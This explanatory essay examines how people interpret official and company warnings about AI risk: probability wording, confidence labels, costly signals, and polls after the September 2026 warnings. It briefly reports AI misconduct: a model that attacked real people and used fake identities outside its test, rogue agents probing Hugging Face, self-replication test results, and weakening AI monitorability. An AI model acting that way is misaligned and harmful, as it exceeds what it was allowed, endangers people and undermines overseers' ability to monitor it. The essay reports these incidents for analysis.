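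*Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* reports another phone experiment, with answers from 1,717 people. The average rating was 4.65 for the risk without precautions, 3.08 for the risk with them, and 4.30 when the question didn't mention precautions. This general rating also correlated more strongly with the rating without precautions (0.77) than with the other (0.50). So people who are asked about a risk in general seem to mostly picture it without precautions. If they do the same with AI, calling a system "high-risk" could raise their ratings even if they believe that the rules work.

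The phone studies are a poor guide to whether such a rise would be a mistake. Scientists have not established a health risk from phone radiation, so a text that describes a precaution and makes people feel more threatened probably makes their beliefs less accurate. But some dangers of AI are well documented, and lawmakers may know things the public doesn't. Someone who worries more about software that infers students' emotions after learning that the EU has banned it may be responding sensibly.

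## How do people read an agency's "likely", "low risk" or "high confidence"?

Under laws like the EU's AI Act, officials sort AI systems into categories without stating a probability. Agencies and expert panels do describe how probable AI dangers are, but often with words such as "likely", "plausible" and "frequently", which readers have to turn into rough odds. In psychology experiments using statements about climate, medicine and military threats, people interpreted the same word in very different ways. These experiments did not use statements about AI, so applying their findings to AI warnings is an inference.

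### What official bodies have written about AI

Governments set up the International AI Safety Report so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give some likelihoods as numbers, but they use words for the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. They caution that including a risk in the report does not imply that it is likely.

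The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published several relevant documents. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people outside the test it was taking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable.

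| Statement | Source | How it expresses likelihood or frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" | Bengio and colleagues | Words |
| AI progress could range from stagnation to beyond human level by 2030 | Bengio and colleagues | "Plausibly" |
| Six years of AI progress could happen in two | Bengio and colleagues | 20% (median AI forecasting expert), 8% (median superforecaster) |
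| Models pass self-replication tests | UK AISI | 5% in 2023, 60% in 2025 |
| Current trends may lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years | UK AISI | "Plausible" |
| Mythos 5 attacks although, when asked, it says that real people would be harmed | Järviniemi and colleagues | "Frequently" (in the abstract) |
| The properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening | Taylor and colleagues | "Many" of them (in the abstract) |

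In these examples, the officials mostly give numbers for what they have measured and use words for what they expect. The exceptions, 20% and 8%, come from outside forecasters. Using words for expectations is partly reasonable, since nobody has a well-tested figure for loss of control, and a single number would hide how much experts disagree.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) cites a suggestion that forecasters also like words because it is harder to show that they were wrong. It also cites several studies in which people preferred to send probabilities as words but receive them as numbers. In one study of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words.

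### Numbers and counts that readers can misunderstand

A precise number can mislead people who mistake what it measures. UK AISI's 60% is a success rate on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In the same report, AISI found no evidence at that time of models trying to do this spontaneously. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of being able to replicate, a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying, and a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the people trying to stop it. The chance of all three would be 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 1 in 17,000. The chances of trying and of getting past people are made up, but the example shows how far a test result can be from the probability of harm.

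The institute also found that, among people without scientific training who wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Many readers will take this to mean that AI users were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the AI group a success rate of about 54%. Multiplying the 20% itself by 4.7 would give 94%.

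Readers can also misjudge vague counts. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the July incident as happening in "a small number of runs". According to Bot Mutiny's news blog post *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the institute had counted 10 runs out of 122 across several models, or 8%. Anthropic counted 9 out of 43 for Mythos 5 alone, or 21%. Someone who read only "a small number" might have guessed 1%. None of these figures measures how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

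The institute's description of the harm also changed. Bot Mutiny quotes it as saying that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In late October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". The earlier wording allows for harm that investigators did not find. The institute may have learned more by October, or may just have simplified the sentence for a blog post. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues write in their abstract that "many" of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, while the accompanying blog post, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), uses "several".

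Most people never see an agency's original sentence. The British government's press release on the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said both that every system tested could still be bypassed and that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. Computer Weekly's headline was *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, while Werner (2025), a post on a company blog, was titled *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. People who saw only one of these headlines could form very different impressions of the same evidence, depending on which one they saw.

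The institute's American equivalent, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish evaluations that included percentages. In September 2025, it reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

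The center still issues draft guidance, and later that month it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News. The phrase is also in the center's new name. Many people use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, so readers who don't know about the new term might think the government is describing something much more powerful than today's systems.

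### Climate reports and the pull toward the middle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Researchers can therefore test whether people understand what the panel meant, regardless of whether the panel is right about the climate. They could test people's understanding of official statements about AI risk in the same way, even though nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe.

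The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues ran such a test in 2009. As Mandel and Irwin describe it, people read sentences from IPCC reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term was meant to convey. One group had no guide to the terms, another could look at the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and a third saw the number in the sentence itself, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]".

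People tended to read the terms as less extreme than the panel intended, giving "very likely" a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. The group with numbers inside the sentences did this less, gave narrower ranges and matched the official definitions best. Having a table to look at helped less. Later studies, including one with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, also found that putting the numbers beside the words worked better.

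Budescu and colleagues also found that people's interpretations varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. If the same is true of AI, people who already fear it will read "likely" as a higher probability than people who think the fear is hype. Both groups could then read the same statement, believe that the agency supports their view, and continue to disagree.

The pull toward the middle would have an especially large effect on warnings about rare disasters. If an agency puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and calls it "very unlikely", a reader who takes that to mean 15% has overestimated the agency's figure by a factor of 1,500. Even a reader who knew the IPCC's definition would learn only that the chance was 10% or less. The IPCC's term "exceptionally unlikely" means 1% or less, but that upper limit is still 100 times the agency's figure.

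### Are numbers enough on their own?

Budescu found that words with numbers worked better than words alone, but no group saw only the numbers, so the experiments couldn't show whether the words helped. Mandel and Irwin added such a group in an experiment with 1,202 people from the United States and Canada. They used NATO's scheme for intelligence analysts, in which "likely" means 60% to 90% and "even chance" means 40% to 60%. Participants read an intelligence assessment about a threat to 1,000 people. The assessment gave the probability as a word, a numerical range, or both.

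The researchers measured agreement with the scheme in three ways. A participant might take "likely" to mean 50% to 80%, with a best guess of 65%.

- The best guess falls inside NATO's range of 60% to 90%, so it counts as correct.
- The best guess is 10 points from the middle of NATO's range, which is 75%.
- The participant's range is 30 points wide, and 20 of those points fall inside NATO's range, so the overlap is 67%.

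People who saw numbers, with or without the word, agreed with the scheme better on all three measures than people who saw only the word. They were also better at telling high probabilities from low ones. Adding the word to the number gave no further improvement. Mandel and Irwin conclude that official lists of probability words are an ineffective way to communicate probabilities.

Adding a word to a number can even make people's risk estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Some saw "up to 1 in 10", and others saw the same figure with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it by far more. "Common" is a normal label for side effects that affect up to a tenth of patients, but in everyday speech it suggests something that happens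 much more often.

This experiment tested whether people understood the message, not whether they believed it. Someone can know that an agency means 70% and still think the true figure is 10%. The agency in the experiment also had an estimate to communicate. Officials have no estimate for much of the risk of losing control of AI, and better wording can't supply one.

Mandel and Irwin's participants were also less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip" when they saw numbers. The blip is a surplus of answers of exactly 50%, which people often give when they mean "I don't know". It might matter a lot when officials describe a risk as having "uncertain likelihood", because some readers may take that to mean a 50% chance, which would be very high for a disaster.

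### Two readers of one sentence

In their December paper, Taylor and colleagues refer to a May 2026 report on how the foundations of AI oversight were "likely to erode without effective intervention". Suppose two people read this sentence. Both know NATO's definition of "likely" and stay within it, but one takes the word to mean 60% and the other 90%.

The two readers also have to decide how likely the sentence's condition, "without effective intervention", is to hold. The first trusts governments and companies to act and puts the chance of effective intervention at 80%. The second puts it at 20%. For simplicity, we assume that oversight won't erode if someone intervenes effectively.

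| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of erosion without intervention | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that nobody intervenes effectively | 20% | 80% |
| Overall chance of erosion | 12% | 72% |

The second reader's overall estimate is six times the first reader's, though neither has misread the sentence. Their different interpretations of "likely" account for a factor of 1.5, and their different estimates of whether the condition will hold account for a factor of 4. Replacing "likely" with "75%" would remove only the smaller source of disagreement. To remove the larger one, the agency would also have to estimate how likely an effective intervention is, which it may be reluctant to do because that means predicting its own government's behavior.

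The gap could be larger, because different organizations define the same word differently. American intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities of 55% to 80%, while the IPCC's range for the word goes up to 100%. Readers of an AI report can't know which definition to use unless its writers tell them.

### "Low risk" and "high confidence"

"Low risk" is harder to interpret than "unlikely" because risk combines probability with severity. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will help cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. An official could call that risk low because the disaster is improbable, but one who multiplies the two numbers would get 1,000 expected deaths and probably wouldn't call it low. A member of the public who hears "low risk" can't tell whether the official took severity into account.

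The label can also reflect how sure the speaker is. Anthropic, for example, raised its misalignment rating to "low" because it had become less certain, so a reader who thought the company had found a greater danger would have partly misunderstood the change.

"Confidence" is also confusing because it describes how good the evidence for a judgment is, not how probable the event is. We can be highly confident that an ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Testers' best guess might also be a 50% chance that a new AI model has some dangerous ability, but they might have little confidence in that guess. The IPCC therefore uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

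Intelligence agencies report confidence too. In January 2025, the CIA said with "low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. The agency was putting the probability above 50% while acknowledging that the evidence was weak. A reader skimming the statement might take "low" to mean that a research-related origin was unlikely. Similarly, if an agency had high confidence that an AI risk was only 1%, a hurried reader might remember only "high" and "risk".

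### How severity affects the reading of probability

People often read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes a worse outcome. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found this in *Communicating environmental risks* (2011), in three experiments that changed how bad an event was but not how often such events normally happen. An official who calls a catastrophic AI accident "unlikely" may therefore leave people with a higher estimate than one who calls a minor accident "unlikely", even if both officials mean 10%.

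In *Tactful or doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert suggested one explanation, which is that people expect speakers to soften bad news. If a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" go deaf, the patient may suspect that the doctor thinks it is probable and is being kind. A patient who hears that they will "possibly" have insomnia has less reason to suspect this. People might likewise assume that a government which "cannot rule out" an AI catastrophe knows something worse and doesn't want to cause panic. This would be reasonable if the official was being tactful, but a mistake if the official meant the words literally.

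People also tend to read a probability word as a lower number when it describes something rare, and they know that most disasters are rare. So "catastrophic" could raise estimates because the outcome is severe, or lower them because it seems far-fetched. Harris and Corner deliberately separated the two effects, but a real warning about AI will usually trigger both. Their experiments don't show which would be stronger for a catastrophe that has never happened.

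Writers themselves can mix severity into a statement about likelihood. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. The more severe an outcome is, the less likely it has to be to merit attention, so a reader who takes "sufficiently likely" to mean 50% has mistaken a judgment about importance for one about probability.

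### Color-coded terror alerts

From 2002 to 2011, the US government rated the risk of terrorism on a single public scale that ran from green ("low") through blue ("guarded"), yellow ("elevated") and orange ("high") to red ("severe"). The presidential directive that set up the system defined risk as including both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, so a change to orange could mean that an attack had become more probable, that a possible attack would be worse, or both. The government never set the national level below yellow, so people could not use it to learn what a safe period looked like.

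In *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004), the sociologist Robb Willer compared the dates of government terror warnings with Gallup polls. A warning was associated with an increase of about 2.75 percentage points in President George W. Bush's approval rating. This suggests that the warnings affected public opinion, but approving of a president is very different from estimating the chance of an attack.

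Brigitte Nacos, Yaeli Bloch-Elkon and Robert Shapiro came closer to measuring beliefs about the danger in *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (2007). They found that television networks covered increases in the alert level much more prominently than decreases, and that more news about the threat was associated with more concern about terrorism as a national problem. Such concern is a measure of salience, not of how probable people think an attack is.

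Neither study can show that the alerts caused the changes, because officials raised the alert level in response to events that could worry people by themselves. They raised it when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and again for public transport after the London bombings of July 2005. Polls taken before and after these alerts would measure the effect of the war or the bombings as well as the alert. Comparing places with and without an alert would help. In August 2004, the government raised the level only for financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, DC. But residents of those areas also had more reason to be afraid, since the government believed they were the targets.

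The same problem would affect polls taken before and after UK AISI disclosed its July incident in August 2026, because AISI's October post describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

### What a direct test would need

The experiments on AI messages described earlier mostly used headlines, articles and invented statements. A direct test would give people a real sentence from an agency and ask for the lowest, highest and best estimate of what the agency meant. The forecasts of faster AI progress in the International AI Safety Report would suit this test because the intended numbers are known. One group could read that forecasters think it "unlikely" that AI will make six years of progress in two, and another that the median estimates are 8% and 20%. Researchers could score each group's answers against those figures.

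Researchers should also ask people for their own estimates of the risk. If people who saw numbers understood the forecast better than people who saw words, but both groups held the same beliefs, clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem. Randomly attributing the same sentence to a government institute, a company or nobody would show how much the source matters. To measure the effect of severity, researchers could keep the word "unlikely" and change only the outcome, from a faulty chatbot to a catastrophe.

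## Do warnings from AI companies raise concern, or do they look like marketing?

Readers who see an AI danger described as "likely" have to work out what the word means. When the warning comes from an AI company, they also have to work out why the company is giving it. The company knows its models better than outsiders do, but it makes money by selling them.

Some people will treat a company's warning as an admission against its own interest and believe it more readily than the same words from a campaigner. Others will discount it as a boast about how powerful the product is, or as a bid for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Pollsters asked about this after a burst of warnings in September 2026, and more Americans thought that AI leaders meant what they said than thought it was marketing. There is much less evidence that the warnings themselves made people more worried.

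### Two ways to read a company's warning

A company that tells the public its product might kill people risks losing customers and attracting regulators. People seldom make up claims that hurt themselves, so by this reasoning a warning from Anthropic about its own models should count for more than the same warning from a competitor. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, which appeared before the September warnings, reports that some executives see such warnings as a sign of genuine concern. It adds that the warnings could backfire on the companies if they encourage voters to demand regulation.

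The companies also have information that outsiders lack. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. A lab's warning may therefore be the public's first hint of a real danger, but outsiders usually can't check it at the time.

Warnings from AI companies can look like marketing because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be very powerful. Axios argues that such talk reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which appeals to investors even as it frightens consumers. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, described the warnings as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence". Axios also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. That doesn't show that the warnings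 brought in the money, since investors had other reasons to want a share of the company.

Companies might also want rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend half. This is less of a concern with California's 2025 law, which puts its main duties on large developers and so does little to shut out small ones. A company that asked for expensive licenses for every developer would deserve more suspicion.

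All of these readings are about motive, and a warning with a selfish motive can still be true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits from warning people about fires, but the risk of fire is real. An AI company can also believe its own warning and profit from it.

### What makes a warning costly

A warning is good evidence that the speaker believes it if people who don't believe it would be unlikely to give it. Harm to the speaker's own interests matters because it deters insincere speakers more than sincere ones. Economists call this a costly signal.

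Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI executive really believes AI could be catastrophic, and then learns what the executive has said or done. This table's percentages for the executive's behavior are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| What the executive does | Chance if the executive believes in the danger | Chance if not | Reader's new estimate that the belief is sincere |
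|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of catastrophe in an interview | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Delays a profitable model because of the danger | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Does not delay the model | 70% | 97% | 42% |

The interview hardly changes the reader's mind, because an executive who only wanted attention might well have given one too. Delaying a model changes it a lot, because few executives would give up the revenue unless they believed in the danger. The last row shows that not delaying is only weak evidence of insincerity, since most executives who believe in the danger wouldn't delay either. They might think that a less careful competitor would release something similar.

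For a sacrifice to make a warning credible, it has to leave the company giving the warning worse off overall. A delay that impresses investors enough to raise the company's share price doesn't qualify, even if it looks like a sacrifice. Sacrifices that the company can't easily undo are also more convincing than promises, which it can quietly drop.

A reader who becomes 91% sure that an executive sincerely believes in the danger still has to decide how much weight to give that belief, which depends on whether people inside the labs are good judges of catastrophic risk.

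### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he also claimed the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Axios counted 142 million views on X alone, though one person can account for several views and X has users all over the world.

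Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, was responding to Coxon. By Wednesday afternoon, members of Congress from both parties had joined in. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

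Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. The New York Times covered it on September 12. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose businesses also develop AI, endorsed the idea. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

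Coxon gave up the most to make his warning. He left a job at one of the world's leading AI companies and accused his own employer, so it is hard to see his warning as marketing for Anthropic. Still, someone who leaves after four months probably gives up less than a veteran would, and Coxon gained an enormous audience. Hubinger kept his job, and a critic could ask why anyone would help build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone. But Hubinger works on making AI safe, and might reasonably think that leaving would make things worse.

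Amodei's essay is the hardest to judge. Calling for everyone to slow down is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone. If every leading American company slowed by the same amount, the companies in front would keep their lead. OpenAI's and Musk's endorsements make it unlikely that Amodei was trying to shut them out, but the three could still benefit together at the expense of newer companies. An actual slowdown would cost them revenue, and they would lose ground to any Chinese companies that carried on. So a slowdown would be strong evidence that the leaders believed their warnings, but asking for one is much weaker evidence.

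We also shouldn't count these warnings as five independent judgments. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all worked at the same company, and Axios describes an Anthropic employee who spends evenings and weekends discussing AI's future with people who share the obsession. People who talk to each other constantly may have reached one conclusion together, so a third colleague's warning adds little to the first two.

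Only some of these statements are official warnings. Amodei's essay is close to one because he heads the company, but Coxon was warning the public about the company. Axios reports that the labs were "in full panic" about public opinion, so if the September warnings were a marketing campaign aimed at the public, it went very badly.

### What the polls found afterward

Politico published the first major poll on September 16. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from September 13 to 15, starting the day after the Times covered Amodei's essay. In the survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17% calling it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

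The poll also asked why AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of Americans said the leaders genuinely believe it, and 26% said the warnings are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Roughly a quarter chose neither answer. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

That conclusion goes too far, because the question was about honesty. People can think Amodei is sincere but wrong, or think the warnings are marketing but fear AI for other reasons. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, at least about 13% saw a risk without thinking the leaders sincere. Their concern can't have depended on trusting the people who gave the warnings.

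The other September polls found widespread worry too:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from September 18, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Most want to slow AI development but not stop it.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll it ran for The Economist from September 18 to 21. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.
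- In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to the warnings that week.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which came out on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

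Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This is compatible with Politico's finding that about half think the leaders are sincere, because a person can believe that AI leaders fear their technology and still distrust them. If both polls are accurate, at least about 24% of Americans (50 + 74 − 100) hold both views.

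### Did concern rise after the warnings?

A poll taken after a warning can't show a rise in concern unless someone asked the same question before it. The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share of Americans who said more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, March 2026) and 53% in September, after the warnings.

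The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September margin was about the same, the margin on the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. The warnings didn't cause a large increase in the share of Americans who expect AI to harm their daily lives, which had already risen 11 points before the warnings.

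A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose 40% of adults heard about the warnings, and one in ten of them changed their answer from "more good" to "more harm". The share answering "more harm" would rise by 4 points, which is within the margin of error. We should expect a change of about this size, because experiments on AI messages have mostly found modest effects, even on people who had just read the message.

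The question also isn't about extinction. Someone who read Coxon's post could become much more afraid that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to be useful at work. Quinnipiac's question on human survival would be a better test, but it is not among the questions Quinnipiac compares with its March results.

It is tempting to fill the gap by comparing different polls, but the result depends almost entirely on which pair we choose:

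| Before the warnings | After the warnings | Apparent change | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | −2 points | Yes |
| 80% concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 73% concerned about AI threatening human survival (Quinnipiac, September) | −7 points | No |
| 71% say AI development is too fast (YouGov for The Economist, by early August) | 64% (AP-NORC, late September) | −7 points | No |
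| 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely (The Argument, around June 1) | 63% of adults see at least a moderate risk (Politico, mid-September) | +36 points | No |

Except in the first row, these comparisons differ in both date and wording, so they can't show whether concern rose or fell. The early August figure, from TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, does show that a large majority already thought AI was moving too fast a month before Coxon resigned.

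YouGov's American polls show that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives between 2023 and September 2026, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But a great deal happened in those three years, and most of the rise could have come before September.

YouGov found in late 2025 that 75% of Britons were already concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. That left little room for a warning to raise the total, but a warning could still have moved people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, which the 75% figure alone would not show.

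An earlier burst of warnings in Britain, about AI's threat to human survival, had little effect on what people thought of first when AI came up. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that during the 2023 AI Safety Summit, when these warnings filled the news, 18% of Britons thought first of that threat and half thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. Both figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had previously asked. The poll measured what came to mind first, not how likely people thought the threat was.

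The distinction may matter for September too. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes The Argument's June poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Because many people already expect disaster but pay little attention to it, a widely discussed resignation could greatly increase attention without changing their estimates of the risk.

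### Jobs, data centers and security incidents

Opinion of AI had been getting worse for months before September, and there were many other reasons for it, most obviously jobs. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%, on a different question about the next ten years.

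Data centers were another reason people disliked AI. In March, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community. Of those opponents, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% mentioned water use. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races as the November midterm elections approached, so candidates were giving people reasons to dislike AI that were unrelated to extinction.

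Other surveys also show that Americans' views of AI have become more negative. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten Americans said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

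These trends explain why so many people were worried in September, but they were gradual, so fear of losing jobs is unlikely to explain any jump in fear of AI within a few days. Security incidents are a more serious rival explanation because they happened at about the same time. Axios says that Washington was already "rattled" by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On the day Politico published its poll, The Express Tribune ran a story about OpenAI's "rogue agents" probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when introducing its September results. Someone who told a pollster that week that AI might threaten humanity could have been thinking of Coxon, the hack, or both.

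The warnings and the incidents may also have strengthened each other. Coxon's accusation might have drawn little attention in a quiet week, and the hack might have seemed like an ordinary security problem if people inside the labs hadn't been saying that AI could kill everyone. If so, their effects can't be neatly separated.

Quinnipiac's results count against the claim that the September warnings made Americans much more negative about AI in general. The warnings could still plausibly have increased fear of extinction, at least for a while, because experiments show that such messages can. But we would need responses to the same extinction question from late August and mid-September to measure any increase, and even then we couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the news about OpenAI's agents.

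### Whom people trust

Americans trust AI scientists, the people likely to know most about AI's dangers, less than they trust scientists in general. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* by researchers including Dror Walter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. Respondents also rated AI scientists as more biased.

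The 0.65-point gap between AI and climate scientists is substantial, at 16% of the scale's range, but people might still listen to AI scientists who warned them about AI. AI scientists scored only 2.33 in 2025 on a question about unintended consequences, compared with 2.99 for climate scientists. The researchers found that concern about such consequences was the main source of the negative views, which means many people distrust AI scientists because they think AI research is dangerous. These people would probably agree with a scientist who warned that it was.

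The study was also about scientists, while the September warnings came partly from chief executives. Views of companies are at least as negative. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies are trying to do by encouraging people to use AI. The poll found that 78% of Americans think the companies want to give themselves more power and 78% think they want to replace human workers, but 71% also think they want to make scientific and medical advances. With a sample of this size, these differences are too large to be chance. Most people see both selfish and worthwhile motives in AI companies, which fits the mixed answers that Politico got about the warnings.

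In the poll Semafor describes, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations.

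Low trust should weaken a company's reassurances more than its warnings. A company has an obvious reason to say that its model is safe, whether or not it is. It has less reason to say that the model is dangerous, so a distrustful listener can dismiss the reassurance and accept the warning without contradiction. This is a problem when a company gives both at once. According to Axios, Amodei has argued that a responsible company should get to the most powerful AI first, with good safeguards, so that reckless rivals don't. His argument combines a warning that the technology is dangerous with a reassurance that his company is careful.

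Suppose a company says its model would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards but only a 3% chance with them. A listener who believes the warning and dismisses the reassurance will end up near 30%, ten times the company's estimate for the model with safeguards. A listener who thinks the warning is marketing may decide the model was never dangerous and end up well below 3%. Both understood the company, but they disagree about which half of its message serves its interests.

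People sometimes agree with a company's forecast despite this distrust. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that nearly six in ten people in the UK agree with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei didn't necessarily persuade them. Six in ten also think that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, so many people may have agreed with him because they were already worried about jobs.

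The AI experiments described earlier varied the content or tone of a warning but not who gave it, so they can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message. The closest evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups, in which an account of a real incident did better than warnings from company leaders. The leaders may be poor messengers for some audiences, but people may also have responded to the incident because it is better evidence than an executive's opinion.

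A better experiment would give everyone the same warning but randomly vary who it came from and what the speaker had given up. One group would be told it came from a chief executive who is still selling the model, another from a chief executive who has delayed its release, and a third from a researcher who has just resigned. Everyone would then say whether the speaker was sincere and estimate the probability of the disaster. If the delay made the executive seem more sincere but didn't change the estimates, people would be judging sincerity separately from accuracy, and companies that wanted people to believe their warnings would need to offer evidence of the danger as well as show that they meant it.

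## Do warnings make people overreact, or stop listening?

Even a warning that people think is sincere might frighten them into believing or demanding more than the evidence justifies, or they might ignore it because they have already heard so many. Officials have a reason to tone warnings down if they fear panic and to strengthen them if they fear indifference, so it matters which problem is real.

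The two worries predict different results:

| What researchers measure | If warnings cause overreaction | If people stop listening |
|---|---|---|
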